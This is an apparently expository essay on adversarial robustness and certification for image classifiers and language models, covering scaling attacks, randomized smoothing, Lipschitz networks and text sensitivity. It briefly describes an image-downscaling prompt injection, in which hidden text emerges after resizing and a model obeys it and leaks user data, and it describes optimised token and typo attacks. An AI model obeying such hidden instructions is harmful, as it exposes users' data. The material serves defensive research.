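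Quiring and colleagues then examined three software libraries in versions from around 2019. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the window at a fixed width for most methods. Pillow widened it in proportion to the reduction in image size, except when copying the nearest pixel. All three also offered area scaling, which averages every pixel in the window. Area scaling weakens an attack but leaves some noise, which they found sometimes still caused a wrong prediction, though not the one the attacker wanted.

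Quiring and colleagues showed manipulated images to 36 people and asked which objects they saw. Most people missed the hidden picture when the image was made for OpenCV or TensorFlow and the reduction was more than fivefold. They always noticed it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the wider window forces an attacker to change much more of the photograph.

A system that hides nothing from its users can therefore be fairly safe from this simple form of attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) likewise concluded that such attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some popular preprocessing methods are vulnerable by default. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reported that attacks that replace the whole scaled image can be detected reliably, even when the attacker knows about the detector.

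Smaller changes are harder to rule out. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) hid an adversarial perturbation instead of a complete picture and found that four of five scaling defences still had exploitable weaknesses. Their attack uses only the model's final label, and they point out that earlier attacks of this type targeted the model without the scaling step.

The problem has also appeared in commercial products. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reported that text invisible at full size could appear when a system shrank an image, and that the model then followed the text as an instruction. The security firm used this method to extract user data from systems including Google's Gemini command-line tool. Testing a classifier with PGD or AutoAttack would not have revealed this weakness, because the model read the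 text correctly.

### Why small benchmarks can't show this

A CIFAR-10 image can hold at most 16 cycles of a stripe pattern across its width. Across an 896-pixel photograph, 16 cycles would mean one cycle every 56 pixels. The highest frequency in a CIFAR-10 test is therefore a low frequency in the photographs that many systems receive, and a CIFAR-10 image cannot contain a 300-cycle pattern.

ImageNet tests at 224×224 still reach only a quarter of the large photograph's highest frequency, and the smaller image has one sixteenth as many frequencies across both dimensions. These tests cover every change to the network's input within the perturbation budget, but they omit the resizing step that determines which changes to the original photograph reach the network.

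A test of the complete system would perturb the original image and let the system resize it. The result would depend on the size of the original and on the scaling software, so one network could have several robust accuracies. Although this would be inconvenient for a leaderboard, it would be useful to someone who has to deploy the network.

### The case for a minimal test

A defender of norm budgets can reply that nobody should expect them to include every invisible change. A small norm is a simple way to choose perturbations that usually leave the correct label unchanged, and a network that fails on them isn't robust. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack only as a minimal test.

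The benchmarks have a good reason to use a norm budget, which is the same for everyone. A limit based on visibility would have to specify the screen, the viewing distance and the background, and two laboratories could easily disagree about it. However, a norm budget can exclude high-frequency changes that people can't see, and the larger budgets some researchers use can allow low-frequency changes that are plainly visible.

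A high score on the standard tests doesn't establish that a product is safe against changes people can't see. For the scaling problem, checking that the system filters images properly before shrinking them is simpler than designing a larger norm budget. There is no equally simple check for fine patterns that survive the filter and exceed the budget, because nobody has yet measured how often such patterns fool a modern adversarially trained network without viewers noticing.

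## Can a guarantee cover every direction at once?

An attack tries only some perturbations, so it can miss a damaging one. Certification instead bounds the network's output over the whole allowed set. If the bound shows that the predicted class cannot change, the guarantee holds for every allowed perturbation, whether it is a checkerboard, a broad gradient or a single bright pixel.

A certificate for an image is a radius within which the prediction cannot change. For a linear classifier, the margin formula gives the exact radius without any search. If the checkerboard classifier gives an image a score of 3.2, the radius is 0.1.

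Guarantees are harder to compute for deep networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so computing time can grow exponentially with network size. Most practical methods therefore compute a radius that may be smaller than the true one. A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy excludes images that the network misclassifies.

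### Averaging removes ripples

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with its average behaviour on noisy copies of the input. To see what averaging does, take a ripple sin(ωt), where ω is the function frequency in radians per unit of distance, and add a normally distributed random number z with standard deviation σ to t. The average is

E[ sin(ω(t + z)) ] = exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωt).

Noise shifts the input across many crests and troughs of a fast ripple, so averaging over the noise nearly cancels the ripple, but it barely changes a slow wave. With σ = 0.05, a ripple with ω = 100, like the one that misled the gradient attack earlier, shrinks to about 4 millionths of its height. A wave with ω = 1 loses only about 0.1% of its height.

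Smoothing applies the same factor along any line through the space of images, so it is a low-pass filter on the function. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the effect as smoothing out jagged regions of the decision boundary.

This filter acts on function frequency, not on fine detail in the image. The checkerboard classifier's score is linear, so the noise averages to zero, smoothing leaves the score unchanged, and a checkerboard fools the smoothed classifier as easily as the original. The classifier with score sin(2π · 50 · m), where m is the image's mean brightness, oscillates rapidly as m changes. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.5 at each pixel of a 32×32 image shrinks this oscillation to about 6 millionths of its original size, which also removes nearly all the information the classifier used to tell the classes apart.

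### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, average the network's votes instead of its scores. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and let p_A be the probability that the network predicts its most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier predicts the most common class. They proved that its prediction cannot change within an L2 radius of

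R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On CIFAR-10, this radius covers a change of almost 3/255 to every colour value at once, in any pattern.

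Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that gives a short proof. With smoothing, if a class has probability p, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of L2 distance the image moves. At worst, this value falls at that rate for the leading class and rises at that rate for the runner-up, so the gap between the two values shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit. The gap therefore cannot close before the image has moved a distance R.

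The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds even if the network's output changes sharply between nearby inputs. R is the largest radius that can be proved from the two probabilities alone, because a linear classifier with the same probabilities fails just beyond R when its boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation.

The checkerboard classifier shows that the formula works without identifying the weak direction. For the image with a score of 3.2, noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes the score by 0.5 × 32 = 16. About 58% of the noisy copies then stay in the original class, and the formula gives a radius of 0.1, exactly the true distance. Testers learned little about worst-case robustness when they only counted errors under random noise, but the 58% vote is enough to prove this radius because the formula calculates it for the worst direction that vote allows.

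### The cost of counting votes

Cohen and colleagues estimate these probabilities because computing them exactly for a deep network is impractical. They run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the leading class, then on another 100,000 to find a value that p_A very probably exceeds. For p_B they use 1 minus that value, which is the worst case. With their settings, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius. On 2019 hardware, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

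The number of copies sampled also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p_A might be slightly below 1, so the certified radius at this confidence is at most about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ.

More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but obscures more of the image. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, σ = 0.25 was best for a radius of 0.5, with a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, σ = 1 was best, but certified accuracy was only 12% and clean accuracy fell to 44%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between images because no single level works well at both small and large radii.

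Researchers have also tried to avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a locally linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. A certificate computed this way is a proof only if the method also accounts for the approximation error.

### Limiting the slope in advance

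Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r moves its vector of class scores by at most L · r. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2 · L · r, so the prediction is safe within an L2 radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

For a network with L = 1 and top two scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no sampling.

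Most ordinary networks have some finite L, but finding a useful value is difficult. Multiplying the layers' individual limits gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times smaller than with L = 1. Designers therefore restrict each layer so that it cannot increase distances.

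For a convolutional layer, this amounts to a limit at every spatial frequency. If the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution treats each spatial frequency separately, multiplying its values across all channels by a matrix. If none of these matrices can lengthen a vector, the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs, whether they differ by fine stripes or broad gradients.

A small L isn't enough by itself. Dividing the checkerboard classifier's weights by 32 reduces its slope to 1 but also divides every score by 32, so the radius in the example remains 0.1. Training therefore has to produce large gaps between the scores while limiting the slope. Brau and colleagues describe loss functions that do this by penalising any image whose gap is smaller than √2 · L · ε.

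The restriction rules out some useful designs, including standard attention layers, the main component of Transformers. These layers have no finite L because the weights they apply to the input also depend on it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids attention and ordinary convolutions. Its network shifts some channels by one position, so that neighbouring parts of the image can mix, and combines the channels with orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths.

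### Following bounds through the layers

Bound-propagation verifiers start with the allowed range of every pixel and compute a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no allowed change to that image can make the network misclassify it.

The ranges can become too wide because the simplest method ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose two pixels a and b can each vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons compute the positive parts of a − b and b − a. Each neuron can reach 0.2, so the method bounds their sum at 0.4. But the neurons can never both be positive, so the true maximum is 0.2. These errors build up over many layers. More precise methods track some of the dependencies but require more computation.

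### How much can researchers certify today?

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the best certified results for L2 perturbations. The table shows results from LipNeXt and from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification.

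| Dataset and method | L2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
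| ImageNet, denoised smoothing | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet, denoised smoothing | 1.5 | 79% | 56% |

At an L2 budget of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as LipNeXt. Smoothing probably benefits from being able to use any pretrained network. Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the larger LipNeXt model has two billion parameters, while the ImageNet system in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* has fewer than 900 million.

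In return, LipNeXt's certificates hold with certainty and take one pass, while smoothing typically takes thousands. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% failure rate unacceptable where security is critical. They also note that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer. With so few images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a standard error of at least 1.5 points.

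Larger Lipschitz networks help. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's argument that fitting data smoothly requires many parameters, though doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On CIFAR-10, a larger LipNeXt model certified fewer images at 72/255 and 108/255 than a smaller one until Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set.

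Comparing certified accuracy fairly with accuracy under attack requires the same norm and budget. The leading L2 network on the CIFAR-10 benchmark keeps 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at 0.42 and can't be higher at 0.5, so the two figures differ by at least 29 points. But they come from different networks, so the difference doesn't measure how many weaknesses AutoAttack missed.

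For L∞ perturbations, RobustBench lists both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for one CIFAR-10 network, a small 2020 model designed for verification. At 8/255 these are 32.24% and 32.64%, so the network's worst-case accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leading network on the same list reaches 73.71% under attack but has no certified figure.

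An L2 certificate is a poor substitute for an L∞ one. The largest perturbation in the usual L∞ budget has an L2 norm of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on 224×224 ImageNet images, so an L2 certificate would need a radius that large to cover the whole budget. *UniCR* (2022) lists a Gaussian smoothing method that certified 43.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ budget of 2/255 but only 5.6% at 8/255. Other kinds of noise can't fully solve this, because *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that if a method uses only the class probabilities, the L∞ radius it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

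Even L2 guarantees still cover only small perturbations. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) says that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and that it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Smoothed classifiers in fog

A certificate covers changes at every spatial frequency within its radius, but not larger changes. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested whether smoothed classifiers are also robust to corruptions and found a weakness at low spatial frequencies.

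They corrupted the test images, then certified a radius around each corrupted image. They averaged these radii, counting misclassified images as zero. They sorted the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C into a low-frequency group (brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow), a middle group (mostly blurs) and a high-frequency group (noise, pixelation and JPEG compression).

For a network trained on images with Gaussian noise, the average radius was 0.461 on clean CIFAR-10 images, 0.435 on the high-frequency group and 0.301 on the low-frequency group. The gaps were larger on ImageNet, where the radius was 0.600 on clean images, 0.385 on the high-frequency group and 0.155 on the low-frequency group.

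Sun and colleagues also computed heat maps by adding single waves with an L2 norm of 4. The average radius stayed large for high-frequency waves but was always below 0.3 for low- and middle-frequency ones. Two stronger training methods had the same weakness.

The cause is probably the training noise, which hides fine detail, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns, and fog alters those patterns. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network had the same weakness even though it did not use smoothing.

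Sun and colleagues report a fall in the robustness guarantees, which shows that a radius measured on clean photographs is a poor guide to the radius on foggy ones. The fall does not mean that any certificate was false. Their CIFAR-10 models used σ = 0.25, and at that setting even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 0.95, so a wave with a norm of 4 is far outside any region that the certificates covered.

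### CIFAR-10-F

Existing corruption sets cover the spectrum unevenly, so a network can rank well on one and badly on another. Sun and colleagues therefore built CIFAR-10-F, a collection of 192 test sets that each concentrate on a different part of the spatial spectrum. The strength of the perturbation at frequency f is proportional to

P(f) / (|f − f_c| + 1)^α,

with random variation of up to 20%. Here f_c is the central frequency, from 1 to 16 cycles per image, and α controls how quickly the perturbation weakens away from it. At three cycles from the centre, the second factor is 1/2 for α = 0.5 and 1/64 for α = 3. P(f) follows the strength of the original photograph at that frequency, within fixed limits. The phases are random, and the complete perturbation has an L2 norm of 8, 10 or 12. The 192 sets come from 16 central frequencies, four values of α and three norms.

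When α is small, a set's central frequency can be misleading, because P(f) is larger at low frequencies and a set centred on the finest detail may still contain plenty of broad variation. The sets with α = 3 separate the frequencies better, and on these the certified radius dipped sharply at low to middle frequencies for several training methods. The perturbations in CIFAR-10-F are random rather than optimized to find the worst pattern in each band. Their norms are also at least 16 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so the dataset tests large corruptions and is not a more thorough search of the benchmark's allowed set.

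Sun and colleagues proposed FourierMix as a remedy. It randomly changes the strengths and phases of the waves in each training image and mixes the result with geometrically altered copies. They combined it with a consistency penalty that encourages similar predictions for different versions of the same image. The table gives average certified radii on CIFAR-10 and the three groups of CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

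| Training | Clean | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 |
| Gaussian noise with a consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.346 | 0.451 | 0.520 |
| Noise and FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.326 | 0.386 | 0.453 |
| Noise and FourierMix with a consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.521 |

Much of the improvement comes from the consistency penalty, which helps even without FourierMix. When both methods have a penalty, FourierMix has almost no advantage at high frequencies over AugMix, an earlier mixture of image transformations. It helps most at low frequencies, as its designers intended, though the low-frequency group still has the smallest radius. On CIFAR-10-F, radii were on average 11.8% larger with FourierMix and the consistency penalty than with AugMix and the same penalty.

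### Certificates with other shapes

Researchers can also change which perturbations a certificate covers. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to image transformations such as zoom blur, and measures the certified radius in the transformation's parameters instead of pixel values. This can cover a blur far larger than any L2 certificate would reach, but only for the transformations the designer includes.

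*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* also mentions using more noise in some directions than in others to certify regions that aren't round. If the noise were three times as strong at high spatial frequencies as at low ones, the certified region would extend three times as far in the high-frequency directions. Such a region could include some of the fine patterns that exceed the usual budgets but are hard to see. However, the network would have to classify photographs whose fine detail had almost disappeared. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on large photographs, but would probably lower it more on CIFAR-10, where networks depend more on that detail.

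## Does the same question arise for text?

Here, "high-frequency" refers to the text counterpart of function frequency, since text has no spatial frequency. A text model receives a sequence of symbols, so instead of moving the input along a line, one can change a single symbol and see whether the output changes. Robustness tests may miss perturbations in text too, because random typos may not include the most damaging edits.

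### Sensitivity and degree

Most of the theory concerns functions that take a string of n bits, each written as +1 or −1, and output +1 or −1. The sensitivity of a function at a string x is the number of single-bit flips of x that change the output. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings.

Any such function has a unique Fourier expansion,

f(x) = Σ λ_P · (the product of the bits in P),

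where the sum runs over all sets P of positions. The degree of a term is |P|, the number of bits in it. If one flips all n bits one after another, a term of degree k changes sign exactly k times, so a high-degree term is the discrete version of a fast wave. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard identity that connects the two ideas:

average sensitivity = Σ λ_P² · |P|.

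The squared coefficients add up to 1, so average sensitivity is a weighted average of the degrees. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Three quarters of the weight is at degree 1 and one quarter is at degree 3, which gives an average sensitivity of 1.5. Counting gives the same answer, because two of the eight strings are unanimous and have sensitivity 0, and the other six have sensitivity 2.

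The parity function on 101 bits reports whether the number of ones is even or odd. It is a single term of degree 101, and flipping any bit changes its answer, so its sensitivity is 101 at every string. For the majority function, a single flip can change the answer only when the vote is 51 to 50, which is true of about 16% of strings. In those strings, flipping any of the 51 winning bits changes the result, so the average sensitivity of majority is about 0.158 × 51, or 8.

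But low sensitivity doesn't make the majority function robust. If a string has 56 ones and 45 zeros, no single flip changes the majority, so the sensitivity at that string is 0. An attacker can still change the answer by flipping six of the ones, whereas six flips at random positions change it less than 3% of the time. The attacker's flips add up because they all reduce the number of ones, just as chosen changes add up for the checkerboard classifier.

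### Do Transformers favour low-sensitivity functions?

Most language models are Transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and combine information from all of them at each layer. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads the input one symbol at a time, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022). They first gave both kinds of network random weights and measured how often flipping one bit of the input changed the output, which is called sensitivity. Most of these tests used 20-bit strings. For a Boolean function picked at random, about half of all flips change the output. Transformers with widely spread random weights were much more likely than LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, but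 the Transformers' was lower.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended much lower in the Transformers. This is the discrete counterpart of spectral bias. In another experiment, the correct answer depended on only a few bits, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The Transformers still learned the correct function almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the errors and did poorly on new strings.

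Hahn and Rofin offer an explanation. A Transformer layer takes weighted averages over all positions, so in a long input one symbol usually has only a small effect. To respond strongly to every symbol, the network has to amplify small differences. Its normalisation step, which divides a vector by its standard deviation, can do this only when that standard deviation is close to zero. A slight change to the weights then destroys the amplification. They proved that for parity on very long inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights produce an average squared error of about 1, no better than always answering 0. Such solutions are hard to find through training.

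To test this, they trained Transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the trained networks became more fragile to weight changes as the inputs grew longer. For majority, the mean and the first bit, this fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. They also labelled all 1,024 ten-bit strings at random and trained networks on up to half of them. The labels these networks gave the remaining strings were less sensitive to changes in the input than the true labels were.

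The theory covers very long inputs and a single pass through the network. When Hahn and Rofin let a Transformer write out the parity of each successive part of the string, every step had low sensitivity, and the fragility stayed low even at a length of about 300. A language model that works through intermediate steps may therefore compute functions it could hardly learn in one pass. The proofs are for encoders, in which every position can use the whole input. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits hold for decoders, which read only what came before.

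In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied how sensitivity varies between strings, not just its average. They proved that almost every Transformer with random weights has many strings of sensitivity 0 once the inputs are long enough. This rules out parity but not majority, which Transformers learned reliably in their experiments. The result does not show how fragile the remaining strings are, such as the 51-to-50 votes in the majority example.

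*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that a preference for low sensitivity also makes Transformers less able to learn some functions when the training inputs contain errors.

### Sensitivity in images and sentences

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues extended the measure to real data in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025). They added random noise to one token at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed. They added the noise to patches for images and to token embeddings for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. They didn't swap in random tokens, because a random token can be too different from the original to count as a small change.

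They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and trained LSTMs and RoBERTa, a Transformer, from scratch on two sets of sentence pairs, MRPC and QQP.

| Data | Network | Share of single-token changes that altered the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision Transformer | 0.5% |
| MRPC | LSTM | 15% |
| MRPC | RoBERTa | 0.2% |
| QQP | LSTM | 9% |
| QQP | RoBERTa | 3% |

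The size of the difference depends on the kind of noise. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the whole image, the ResNet was only about twice as sensitive as the Transformer, rather than 17 times. They prefer single-token noise because it separates the architectures more clearly, but an attacker can change the whole image. The text noise was also large. Its variance was 15, compared with about 1 for the normalised embeddings, so the noise was nearly four times as large as the embedding. Weaker noise, with a variance of 4, gave similar results.

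The same paper's robustness results are only for images. Vision Transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks on almost all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Training a Transformer to be less sensitive to noise improved its accuracy further, particularly under noise and blur. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is decent evidence that low sensitivity helps against corruptions. But Vasudeva and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, and results from adversarial training show that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions can differ.

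They also prove a bound for bit strings. If each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise becomes random, a function with a maximum sensitivity of S changes its answer with probability at most

½(1 − ρ^(S²)).

For the majority function on 101 bits with ρ = 0.99, the bound is 50%, but the output changes only about 3% of the time. Even a tight bound of this kind would apply only to random errors, not to errors an adversary chooses.

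### Typos and rewordings

Common robustness tests for language models introduce typos, replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5's losses were comparable to those of models with public weights. Paraphrases written by a language model did less harm and sometimes improved accuracy.

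Paraphrasing can lower scores only slightly on average but a lot in some cases. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that Llama-2-13b-chat could score twice as high on the best wording of a request as on the worst, although the wordings meant the same. A tester who tries one paraphrase per question will usually miss the worst one.

Typos and synonyms can also be chosen deliberately rather than at random. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) searched for the character and word changes that most reduced the performance of Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5. An edit that looks like an ordinary typo can therefore be part of an attack, so evaluators have to report how they chose the edits as well as what kind they used.

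### Random and optimised tokens in the same models

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues applied both kinds of change to 300 Wikipedia passages and tested them on the same six language models: four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two small versions of Qwen2.5 (2024). The attack picked positions at random, used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, tried them, and kept the one that raised the loss most. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions.

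The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2. The loss measures how improbable the text is according to the model, and output change is the share of the generated text that differs from the original output.

| Change to the text | Loss, 5% changed | Loss, 30% changed | Output change, 5% | Output change, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0% | 0% |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 13% | 42% |
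| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 51% | 80% |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.52 | 18% | 57% |
| Optimised tokens | 5.38 | 11.03 | 25% | 64% |

Optimised tokens did more damage than random ones in all six models, whether 5% or 30% of tokens were changed. The gap in loss was between 0.53 and 0.65 at 5%, and between 1.2 and 2.5 at 30%. The gap in output change was only 3 to 8 percentage points.

That gap is much smaller than the one between corruption and attack scores for ordinary image classifiers. This may be partly because a random token is already a drastic change, which leaves less room for an attack to do worse. The measures also differ, since Chan and colleagues measured loss rather than accuracy on a task, and their loss seems to include the loss on the replacement tokens themselves. A good model should assign low probability to a nonsensical token, so a higher loss isn't necessarily a failure.

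The search was also weak, so the worst-case gap is probably larger than the one in the table. It didn't look for the most damaging positions, and a longer shortlist of candidate tokens would have made it stronger. At the 30% rate, the loss rose from 8.91 with one candidate per position to 11.65 with a hundred. The candidate that the gradient ranked highest was barely more damaging than a random token, and most of the attack's strength came from trying alternatives.

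Typos appear more harmful than the attack at the 5% rate, but the rates are measured in different units. Changing 5% of characters puts a typo in about 23% of five-letter words, while the attack changed at most 5% of tokens. The synonym rate is measured in words. The only fair comparison in the table is therefore between random and optimised tokens.

### Where the analogy with images fails

An image attack can use arbitrarily small perturbations and follow the gradient in tiny steps. The smallest edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole symbol, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of such a large change. Adding noise to embeddings, as Vasudeva and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the noisy embeddings generally don't correspond to any text a user could type.

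Small edits to text can also change the correct answer. Replacing one letter turns "the treatment is now recommended" into "the treatment is not recommended", and a model that gives the same answer to both has made a mistake. Image perturbations within the usual budgets change the correct answer much less often.

Text has no agreed norm either. Counting changed characters makes "now" and "not" almost identical and puts a faithful paraphrase very far from the original. Token counts are ambiguous because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) tested models on identical text with different splits, some of them adversarial. Under a character budget, such a change has size zero, although the model receives a different input.

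Average sensitivity is also limited as a measure for language because it gives equal weight to every possible string, and almost all strings are gibberish. A model's average could be low even if the model were fragile on the few strings that people write. The degree of a Fourier term counts how many symbols interact, not how fine a pattern they form, so a tester can't confine a text attack to a "high-frequency band" as they can with the images given to a vision-language model.
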